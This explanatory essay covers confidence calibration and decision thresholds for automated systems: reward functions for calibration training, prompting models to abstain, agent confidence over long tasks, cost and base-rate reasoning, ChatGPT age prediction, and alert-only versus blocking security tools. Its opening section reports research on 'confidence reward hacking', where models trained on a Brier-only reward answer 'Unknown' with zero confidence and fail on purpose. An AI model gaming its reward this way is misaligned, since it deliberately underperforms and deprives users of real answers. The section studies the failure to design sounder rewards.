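A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get the maximum reward by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of zero. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the average reward with honest confidence is −p(1 − p), which is zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this exploit as confidence reward hacking and identifies which rewards prevent it. Adding one point for a right answer is enough, because the average honest reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. But if the Brier part counts double, the average is p(2p − 1), which is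 negative when p is between 0 and one half, so on a hard question the model does better by failing on purpose.

The reward with the added point equals the average score in a version of the penalty game above. In this version, an examiner draws a threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), so low values are more likely than high ones. The examiner counts the model as answering if c is above t, and as abstaining otherwise. Each wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 3 when t is 0.75. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. In effect, this reward trains the model for every threshold at once, which suits a plant that sets different thresholds for alerts and cut-offs.

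Tan and colleagues compared these and other rewards on three small models. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four sets of maths and reading questions, and Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) on some of those sets. The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the medium-difficulty questions in three of the sets. For the altered version of HotpotQA, a reading test, they removed two source documents at random from each question.

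| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Altered HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers plus double-weight Brier | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Right answers plus Brier | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |

Using the Brier score alone as the reward destroyed the model's ability to answer. The double-weight version of the reward did not harm accuracy on BigMath but destroyed it on DeepMath, so a flawed reward can look fine on one set of questions. On the altered HotpotQA, the double-weight version reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as expected from the formula. Some answers had become "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

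Models trained only for right answers were generally the most overconfident, while a reward with a balanced Brier term left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated on BigMath. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models mostly erred in the intended direction. Favouring underconfidence seems attractive for a system that takes disruptive actions, but the most cautious reward reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on medium DeepMath questions to 22.6%, even though in theory it gives no incentive to fail. The experiments cover only small models, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to large ones.

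### Asking for caution in the prompt

Most organisations that use a language model cannot retrain it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prompt can do without retraining. Their prompt asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 70% confident.

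The I-CALM evaluation used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the evaluation required it to guess, to show whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a right answer. It compared I-CALM with asking the question plainly, with permitting the model to say "I don't know", and with setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence so that it answered as many questions as under I-CALM. Each table cell gives the share of questions answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong.

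| Model | Plain question | "I don't know" allowed | Threshold on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% wrong | 29.0%, 22.0% wrong | 56.4%, 32.3% wrong | 56.4%, 35.5% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% wrong | 70.4%, 32.5% wrong | 70.6%, 33.0% wrong | 70.6%, 32.2% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3%, 68.3% wrong | 0.2%, 12.1% wrong | 44.7%, 57.1% wrong | 44.7%, 51.5% wrong |

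I-CALM made all three models more selective. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and still answered 81% of those it would have got right. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and was worse at picking the ones it would get right.

I-CALM's gain over a simple threshold is less clear. Zong and colleagues report that it improved the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. Most of that average gain comes from Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the three models, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini did 8% worse than with the threshold.

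The models also did not use the payoffs to calculate when to abstain. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the break-even confidence rose from 70% to more than 99%, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining, far more than any answer could earn, the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. Announcing a reward for caution changes how often a model abstains, but it doesn't set a confidence threshold. A plant using a threshold of 75% should enforce it in a gate outside the model, after checking the confidence scores against labelled cases.

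### Tasks with many steps

A language-model agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. If each step has a 99% chance of success and every step must succeed, the chance of completing the task is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

That calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Lin and colleagues give an example in which confidence is calibrated for each step but not for the whole task. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

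In practice, multiplying the probabilities of success at each step can underestimate or overestimate the chance of completing the whole task. Steps tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the product too low. In one long task, the product for the first 20 steps was 0.49, but 62% of runs completed them without a mistake. Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain.

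An agent's confidence score can become outdated when it finds new evidence partway through a task. An agent that searches a plant's logs may accept a stale record and then reason confidently from a false premise. The score it gave before the search doesn't account for the record, and its later scores may assume the record is correct. A single final score doesn't show which steps are uncertain. A score of 0.5 could mean ten steps that each have about a 93% chance of being correct, or nine safe steps and one with a 50% chance. In the second case, a person could resolve the uncertainty by checking one step, if they knew which one.

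Lin and colleagues measured how agents' confidence changes during a task by asking them at every step how confident they were in their current action and how likely they were to succeed overall. The agents answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and did chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, in at most 50 steps each. The gap in the table is the average stated chance of success at a step minus the actual success rate among the runs that reached that step, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

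| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would matter most, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 readings. In ALFWorld, part of the reason is that successful runs finish early, so most runs still going after 40 steps are failing, and the agents did not lower their estimates to match. An average over the whole run can hide this overconfidence, as can a pooled reliability diagram. Isotonic regression on the pooled HotpotQA readings cut the average calibration error for Qwen2.5 from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the late gaps.

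Lin and colleagues compared the agent's own forecast, the product of its step confidences, and a baseline that used only the number of steps so far, and found that no method did best throughout. They measured how well each separated successful runs from failed ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance.

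- On ALFWorld the step counter won, with 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. The agents' own forecasts reached 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's was worse than chance, so its more confident runs were more likely to fail. The product did better, at 0.73 and 0.66.
- On HotpotQA the product separated Qwen's runs best, at 0.63, against 0.59 for the forecast and 0.56 for the step counter. With Gemini, both the product and the forecast beat the step counter at this, but were much worse calibrated.

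Lin and colleagues did not test repeated sampling, probes or models trained to judge whole runs, so their results only compare methods that need little compute. The results do suggest that any confidence score used in a long task should at least predict failure better than the number of steps taken.

In ALFWorld, software with access to the correct plan could identify each agent's first mistake. That mistake came, on average, about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Average confidence in the mistaken action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so a low-confidence gate would probably have missed most of these mistakes, as it missed most of Santillana's unseen attacks on the second dataset. In about six in ten of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to being as close to the goal, in steps, as it had been before the mistake. But only 10%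 of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded after a mistake, largely because the agents had used up their steps recovering from it.

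## Setting the threshold: costs, base rates and the option of asking

Calibration can make a score of 0.6 mean a 60% chance of an intruder, but the water plant's engineers still have to decide whether 60% is enough to disconnect a controller, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Acting or doing nothing

Suppose for now that the software can only disconnect the controller or leave it alone. Let p be the calibrated probability that an intruder has hijacked it, F the cost of a wrongful action and M the cost of a miss. Right decisions cost nothing. If the software disconnects the controller, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Disconnecting is cheaper when

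(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the managers set F at 100 and M at 50, because a cut-off leaves the chlorine pump unsupervised and they expect most intruders only to look around. The software should then act above a threshold of 100/150, or about 0.67. The units don't matter, since doubling both values leaves the threshold unchanged.

If the managers instead feared a mass poisoning and set M at 9,900, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and the software should disconnect even a controller that is 98% likely to be healthy. Low confidence alone therefore does not justify the less disruptive response. The rule of thumb works when a wrongful action is at least as harmful as a miss, but it can fail badly when a miss is far more harmful.

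### Adding an alert

Now let the software alert an operator instead. Reviewing the alert costs r every time, and if the threat is real, the delay costs a further d. Assume that the operator always answers and is always right, which real reviewers are not. The expected cost of an alert is r + pd, which gives two comparisons:

- Alerting beats doing nothing when r + pd < pM, or p > r / (M − d), as long as M is greater than d.
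- Alerting beats acting when r + pd < (1 − p)F, or p < (F − r) / (F + d).

With F = 100, M = 50, r = 1 and d = 10, the first threshold is 1/40, or 0.025, and the second is 99/110, or 0.90. The table shows the expected cost of each response at four probabilities.

| Probability of an intruder | Do nothing | Alert | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 99 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 7 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 9 | 20 |
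| 0.95 | 47.5 | 10.5 | 5 |

At a probability of 0.80, the two-option rule would disconnect the controller at an average cost of 20, while asking costs 9. The option of asking raises the threshold for disconnecting from 0.67 to 0.90, and the software should ask at any probability from 0.025 up to that threshold.

The alert band shrinks as d, the penalty for delay, increases. It runs from 0.05 to 0.76 when d is 30, and from 0.20 to 0.68 when d is 45. Its two ends meet when d is about 48.5. When d is 49, the formula for the lower end gives 1 / (50 − 49) = 1, so an alert never beats doing nothing, and the software again has only two options, with a threshold of 0.67. Emergency braking is close to this case, because the crash may happen before the driver can answer.

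The band surrounds the two-option threshold because an answer is worth most there. At 0.67, either choice without asking has an expected cost of 33, all of which an instant, correct answer would save. At 0.01, the answer would save only 0.5, which is less than the cost of the review. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to language-model agents, which ask the user a question only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden on the user. These agents did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. A fixed confidence threshold needs retuning for each task, partly because the stakes differ.

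### Chow's rule and its descendants

The idea of letting a classifier reject a case at a fixed cost goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should do so. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question, it should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and reject the case in between (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If c is 0.2, the system rejects every case with a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The alert rule gives the same thresholds when F and M are both 1, r equals c and delay has no cost.

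The 2020 paper also points out that a system using this rule doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Engineers with few labelled cases can therefore concentrate on making the scores accurate near their thresholds.

Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one threshold between withholding and testing and another between testing and treating. These thresholds account for the test's reliability and risks, so using them does not require assuming that the reviewer is always right.

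*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases that could plausibly belong to either class, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. A cost-based threshold such as Chow's rule handles only ambiguity, so it misses an unfamiliar attack that the detector confidently labels harmless, as Santillana's detector often did.

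Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applied the three-way rule to robots that take instructions from people. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and Derner assigned each response a cost. The table gives the costs for clear and unsafe instructions. (Derner's full version also covers ambiguous and infeasible ones.)

| Response | Instruction is clear | Instruction is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
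| Execute | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If the instruction is unsafe, executing it costs 18 more than asking. If it is clear, asking costs 1 more than executing. The robot should therefore execute only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18 / (18 + 1), or about 0.95. By the same method, it should refuse when that probability is below 0.4 and ask when it is between the two thresholds. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 would raise the threshold for executing to 0.99.

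Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and tested it with three small language models. On new household instructions, the gate's average cost was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for alternatives that included prompting the model directly and telling it the costs. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across all its tests, but it needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. Its advantage was less consistent in two new robot settings, where its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. Derner scored the methods on the costs the gate was built to minimise, which favours the gate over methods that ignored those costs.

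The experiment also showed that a coarse score can stop a robot from acting at all. A simpler gate asked the model the same question ten times and used only the vote. Votes are often unanimous, and every unanimous vote for "clear" gets the same calibrated probability. If 90% of the instructions with such a vote are clear and the rest are unsafe, none can pass a threshold of 0.95, so the robot never executes anything. With two of the six model configurations, the vote-only gate never executed a clear instruction. Derner's full gate avoided this by combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

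### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

The p in these formulas is the probability of an attack given what the system has observed. It differs from the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that set off an alarm. The water plant's detector caught 90% of intruders, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

A much better detector has the same problem when attacks are rarer still. Suppose it catches 99% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, and faces one attack per 100,000 events. Out of 10 million events, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is right is

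99 / (99 + 10,000) = 0.0098

or about 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument with a small computer network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise this to 66%. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be correct if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because good data were lacking, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are very rare.

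With the costs from the worked example, an alarm that is right about 1% of the time (0.0098) falls below the alert threshold of 0.025, so logging it has the lowest expected cost. For the same alarm to justify automatic disconnection, which has a threshold of 0.90, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 900,000 harmless events. But if the cost of a missed attack were 500 instead of 50, the alert threshold would fall to 1/490, or about 0.002, and the operator should look at every alarm even though 99% of them are false.

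A score calibrated on the plant's own traffic already reflects the base rate, so engineers should not correct for it again. They do need to correct the score if the vendor calibrated it on test data in which half the sessions were attacks.

Voice assistants can also use the wrong probability, by relying only on confidence in the transcript. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) argues that, before carrying out a command, an assistant needs the probability that it heard the words correctly, that the speaker was addressing it, and that the speaker is allowed to give the command. If a television says "order more milk", the assistant may transcribe the words perfectly and still be wrong to place the order. Adding a gate that weighed such evidence cut the share of overheard speech that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The assistant still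 served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming that its questions to users succeeded.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Irreversible actions need a higher threshold, partly because permanent harm makes F larger. For example, wrongly wiping a controller's memory does more harm than wrongly disconnecting it.

Latif and colleagues show how the bar rises with F. They let G be the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the effort of answering a question that settles the matter. The expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)C and that of asking is G − κ, so acting is at least as good when

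p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

If G is 10 and κ is 1, the threshold is 0.95 when a wrong action causes a loss of 10, and 0.999 when it causes a loss of 990.

The other reason, which applies even if F stays the same, is that waiting lets a system get better evidence before deciding whether to take an irreversible action. In the worked example, F was 100 throughout, and the threshold for acting rose from 0.67 to 0.90 only because the software could wait for a reviewer.

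A system can also wait for another signal before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, or ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. In the example with one attack per 100,000 events, each alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as during a harmless event, so one alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to 91%, just over the threshold for disconnecting. In practice, the alarms may not be independent, since a maintenance script that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again.

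Waiting also has drawbacks, which is why the formulas include d and M, and the effects of inaction can be as irreversible as those of action. An operator who reconnects a controller cannot take back over-chlorinated water that has already reached people's taps.

A quickly reversible action often avoids the dilemma. Suppose the software can disconnect the controller and call the operator at the same moment, and the operator soon reconnects a healthy one, so that a needless cut-off costs 5 instead of 100. The expected cost is then r + 5(1 − p), compared with r + 10p for an alert alone. The temporary cut-off is better when

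p > 5 / (5 + 10) = 0.33

This is the two-option rule with the cost of delay replacing the cost of a miss. At a probability of 0.6, the software should now cut the connection first and ask afterwards. Taking the permanent action without review, which still has a cost of 100 if it is wrong, would be worthwhile only above 0.99. These results assume that the operator reconnects the controller promptly and that the pump can tolerate the disconnection until then.

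### Whether lives and liberty can have a price

Many people will object that some of these harms can't be measured against each other. Nobody can say how many needless shutdowns are as bad as a death, or how many undetected frauds are as bad as one innocent person losing their benefits.

The usual reply is that any threshold sets a price anyway. If a system with two options acts above a threshold t, its operators are behaving as if

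F / M = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.95, one wrongful action counts as much as 19 misses, and at 0.5 it counts as much as one. The English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would correspond to a threshold of 10/11, or 0.91. A system has an implied threshold even if nobody chooses a number. If it never acts, its threshold is 1, which means that no number of misses can outweigh one wrongful action.

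The reply is right that operators cannot avoid the trade-off, but the weights implied by a threshold are accurate only if the scores are calibrated. When an alert is available, the threshold for acting no longer depends on M. It then shows how operators weigh a wrongful action against review and delay, and the weight they give a miss affects the lower threshold instead. The formula also gives no reason to think that the weights are fair, or that the people who chose them had the right to. Someone who believes that punishing an innocent person violates a right, whatever the benefits to others, rejects adding up harms at all, and pointing out an implied ratio does not refute that view.

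Some of the literature treats the costs as value judgements. Derner describes the robot's costs as "a preference rather than an estimate". *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original medical model for leaving out the decision-maker's values, and reformulates it to include them.

Another approach is to limit how often the system abstains instead of assigning costs to outcomes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does this because the costs are usually unknown in practice. A plant could decide, for example, that its operators can review 20 alerts a day. It is easier to agree on that number, or on a conformal limit on wrongful actions, than on the value of a life. But either limit still sets a threshold, and therefore a trade-off that nobody has examined.

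Managers often don't need to know exactly how the harms of the two errors compare. If they disagree about whether a wrongful disconnection is as bad as one missed intruder or as four, the two-option threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.8. They would all disconnect when the probability of an intruder is 0.9 and all hold off when it is 0.3, so they only need to settle their disagreement for cases between 0.5 and 0.8. The disagreement is harder to settle when the two errors harm different people.

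### OpenAI's default for users of uncertain age

OpenAI has a default for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users, when it is unsure of a user's age. In September 2025, *Building towards age prediction* announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, and said ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when OpenAI was not confident or had incomplete information. OpenAI wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". It began the rollout in January 2026 and launched a separate teenage version on 18 August. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users get this version by default if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

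According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the age-prediction model uses signals such as account age, the times of day when a user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. The restricted content includes graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

In the two-option rule, p is the probability that the user is a minor, F is the cost of restricting an adult and M is the cost of giving a minor the adult version. OpenAI has not announced a threshold, but restricting users whose age is in doubt makes sense only if M is larger than F. If one missed minor is as bad as four needlessly restricted adults, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. People may disagree about whether restriction is the less disruptive option, since an adult who loses features would call it the more disruptive one.

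OpenAI chooses the threshold, but its users bear the consequences of both kinds of error. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version lose access to some content, and can get it back by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teenage version, they can verify at any time, but verification is not available for every account.

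Here the system acts first and the review comes later, and being able to undo a mistake is a good argument for a low threshold. But adults must give up personal information to get the review. OpenAI called asking for ID "a privacy compromise for adults". *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, an article in TechRadar, reports complaints from adults who were put in the teenage version and felt that getting out invaded their privacy.

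The opposite error, treating a minor as an adult, has no such remedy. A 15-year-old with the adult version has little reason to report it, and parents may not know. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's access controls, OpenAI will hear much more about adults it wrongly restricted than about minors it failed to identify.

Little is publicly known about how often either error happens. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million of them were classified as adults.

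That figure is a miss rate, the share of minors whom the system treats as adults, so it does not mean that 12% of the accounts treated as adult belong to minors. Suppose there are 900 million adult users and the system wrongly restricts 5% of them. The 5% is invented for this example because OpenAI has published no such rate. The adult version would then have 855 million adults and 12 million minors, so 1.4% of its users would be minors. The teenage version would have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so a third of its users would be adults.

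A test by a children's advocacy group suggests that the default may often fail to take effect. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty and locker combinations. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week on a few accounts is too little to estimate an error rate, and the system might need a longer history. But the default protects only users whose age the system treats as uncertain, and a false birth date may be enough to prevent that.

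The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as underage. This would set the threshold close to zero. Far fewer minors would get through, but every adult who declined to show their face or an ID would lose access to ChatGPT.

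## Alert-only modes in security, and when systems are allowed to block

Security teams usually run a new detector in alert-only mode at first, so that a false positive only takes up someone's attention, and let it block activity once they trust it. Some teams leave a detector in alert-only mode permanently, which is safe only if somebody acts on the alerts.

### Watching a copy or sitting in the path

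An intrusion detection system watches a copy of the traffic. At the water plant, a network switch would send the detector a duplicate of every message, while the originals went straight to the controllers. If the detector crashed, the pumps would carry on as before. But by the time it found a malicious command in the copy, the controller would usually have received the original.

An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop a malicious command before it arrives. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* calls this an inline sensor and describes passive sensors as more common.

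An inline system can do harm without blocking anything. It delays every message slightly, and if it fails, traffic stops unless engineers have fitted a bypass. Plant operators would probably want the bypass so that the control room can still reach the pumps, but an attacker could then get past the system by crashing it.

A passive detector can also be disruptive if its alerts feed another device, such as a firewall that blocks any address the detector flags. To find out whether a system is really alert-only, engineers have to trace everything its output can trigger.

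Other kinds of security software offer the same choice.

| Where | Alert-only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| A website's list of approved script sources | The browser runs a script from an unlisted source and reports it | The browser refuses to run the script |
| Email that falsely claims to come from a company | The receiving server delivers it as usual and reports it | The server rejects it or sends it to spam |
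| Programs on an office computer | The computer runs an unapproved program and logs that it would have blocked it ("audit mode") | The computer refuses to run the program |
| A plant's control network | A detector reads a copy of the commands | A firewall drops forbidden commands |

Passive monitoring is the usual choice in operational technology because some old controllers malfunction when they receive unexpected traffic, and a dropped command can leave a valve in the wrong position. The 2025 joint guidance also supports this choice, since it favors having a person decide. The general US guide to both kinds of system, NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), is much older but still in force. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

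### From alerting to blocking

When a team does want a detector to block, it usually promotes it in stages. At the water plant, the process might go like this:

1. The detector runs silently on live traffic and records every disconnection it would have made.
2. Staff label these would-be disconnections by finding out whether there really was an intruder each time.
3. Engineers fix the causes of the false positives. If a contractor's monthly maintenance script keeps setting off the detector, they might exempt it, although an intruder could then hide behind the exemption.
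4. They turn on blocking for a small group of machines that the plant can do without for an hour, such as a few office computers and one pump with a manual bypass.
5. They widen the group step by step, and stop if wrongful disconnections exceed an agreed rate.
6. Throughout, they keep a way back, which means both a switch that returns the detector to alert-only mode and a method of undoing the blocks it has already made.

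The silent run shows how often the detector would block something wrongly, but not what each block would do. If controller 7 resets its dosing rate whenever it reconnects, the log records only that the detector would have disconnected it. Engineers learn about the reset only by disconnecting the controller, so they start with a small group. A short silent run will also miss legitimate work that happens once a year, such as a planned shutdown.

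Teams can get stuck at the third step, because there is always another false positive to fix. The detector then stays in alert-only mode for years without anyone having decided that it should.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the silent run includes n harmless sessions and the detector would not have blocked any of them. If its true rate of wrongful blocks is q, and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

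(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, and from the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean run of 3,000 sessions therefore supports only the claim that the detector wrongly blocks under 0.1% of harmless sessions. With 100,000 sessions a year, that could still mean 100 wrongful disconnections. To support a claim of fewer than ten a year, the plant would need 30,000 clean sessions, or nearly four months of traffic. One wrongful block in the trial raises the limit to about 4.7 / n. If the engineers then fix the rule that caused it, they have to start counting again on new sessions, because they used the old ones to make the fix.

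Another option is to count blocks instead of sessions. If all 30 disconnections the detector would have made were correct, up to 10% of its future ones could still be wrong. Showing that at least 99% are correct takes about 300 correct ones in a row. The plant's detector catches nine intruders a year, so this would take more than 30 years. A security company that watches thousands of customers' networks can collect 300 cases much sooner, which helps explain why customers often rely on the vendor's judgement about when to block.

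The rule applies only if the trial resembles later conditions. If five engineers produced all 3,000 sessions using the same few programs, the evidence is closer to five cases than to 3,000. A trial also proves nothing about types of machine it left out.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of the Microsoft Defender security products that companies use, blocks attacks by itself. According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and finally cuts them off. A single suspicious sign, such as one odd file, is not supposed to be enough to trigger a block.

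Its actions vary in how much they restrict:

- To contain a user, Defender makes the devices it protects refuse that account's attempts to log in, open files or communicate. The account still exists in the company's directory.
- To disable a user, it suspends the account in the directory itself.
- To contain a device, it blocks communication to and from that device. It can do the same for the network address of a device it doesn't manage.
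- To isolate a device, it blocks most of the device's own network traffic but keeps the connection to the security services, so that staff can still investigate and release it.

Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of "99% or higher" for containment actions, based on production data. Confidence here means a detector's precision, the share of its hits that are real attacks. The figure describes how accurate a detector's hits have been, not the probability that a particular laptop is under attack. Up to one hit in 100 may be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

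The 99% is Microsoft's own figure. Microsoft decides which hits were right by combining expert classification, machine learning outputs and correlation between products. Some of the evidence for the detectors therefore comes from related software, which could make the same mistakes. The precision at a single company may also differ from the overall figure, as happened with Jev's calibration.

Microsoft promotes detectors in much the same way as the water plant would. It tests new ones in audit mode, gradually releases those that meet its standard, and keeps evaluating them after release.

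Microsoft illustrates device isolation with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malicious code. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender took 128 seconds to isolate the machine: 102 to correlate the alerts and choose isolation, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it. It isolated only that machine because it found no sign that the attack had spread. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity there. The case shows how little time a human reviewer would have had, but Microsoft chose it as an example of success and published no comparable account of a wrongful isolation.

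Defender acts on weaker signals for the most important machines. Fenigshtein (2025) explains in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that machines such as domain controllers, which manage logins for a whole company, have less routine activity. Attacks therefore have a higher base rate in the activity on these machines, so an alert is more likely to be real.

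According to Fenigshtein, who writes for Microsoft, this approach stopped attacks on important machines several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered it. In another 40%, it let Defender act on weak signals in attacks it would previously have missed. The article does not report how often the system acted wrongly on these machines, though cutting off the wrong one could lock out every employee.

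Customers can exempt particular users, network addresses or groups of devices, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. To opt out completely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why, and it will still get the alerts. Security staff can reverse any of the actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to release a device or re-enable a user from the incident's page.

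In this product, blocking is the default and a customer has to ask for alert-only mode. Ransomware can encrypt a company's files before an analyst has read the first alert, so missing an attack does serious harm and responding late is nearly as bad. Given that harm, acting first is also the better choice under the formulas in the previous section, provided that staff can undo a mistake quickly.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

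The 2013 breach at Target, a US retailer, shows what can go wrong when a company chooses to have its security software send alerts without blocking threats. Late that year, thieves installed malicious software on Target's tills and stole the details of about 40 million credit and debit cards. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses.

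The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November and had infected most of the tills by 30 November. That day they also installed software on a Target server to move the stolen data out, and updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. A FireEye detection system reportedly sent an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not react, and had not allowed the FireEye system to delete such software automatically. Data left the network for two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target executives told Congress that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

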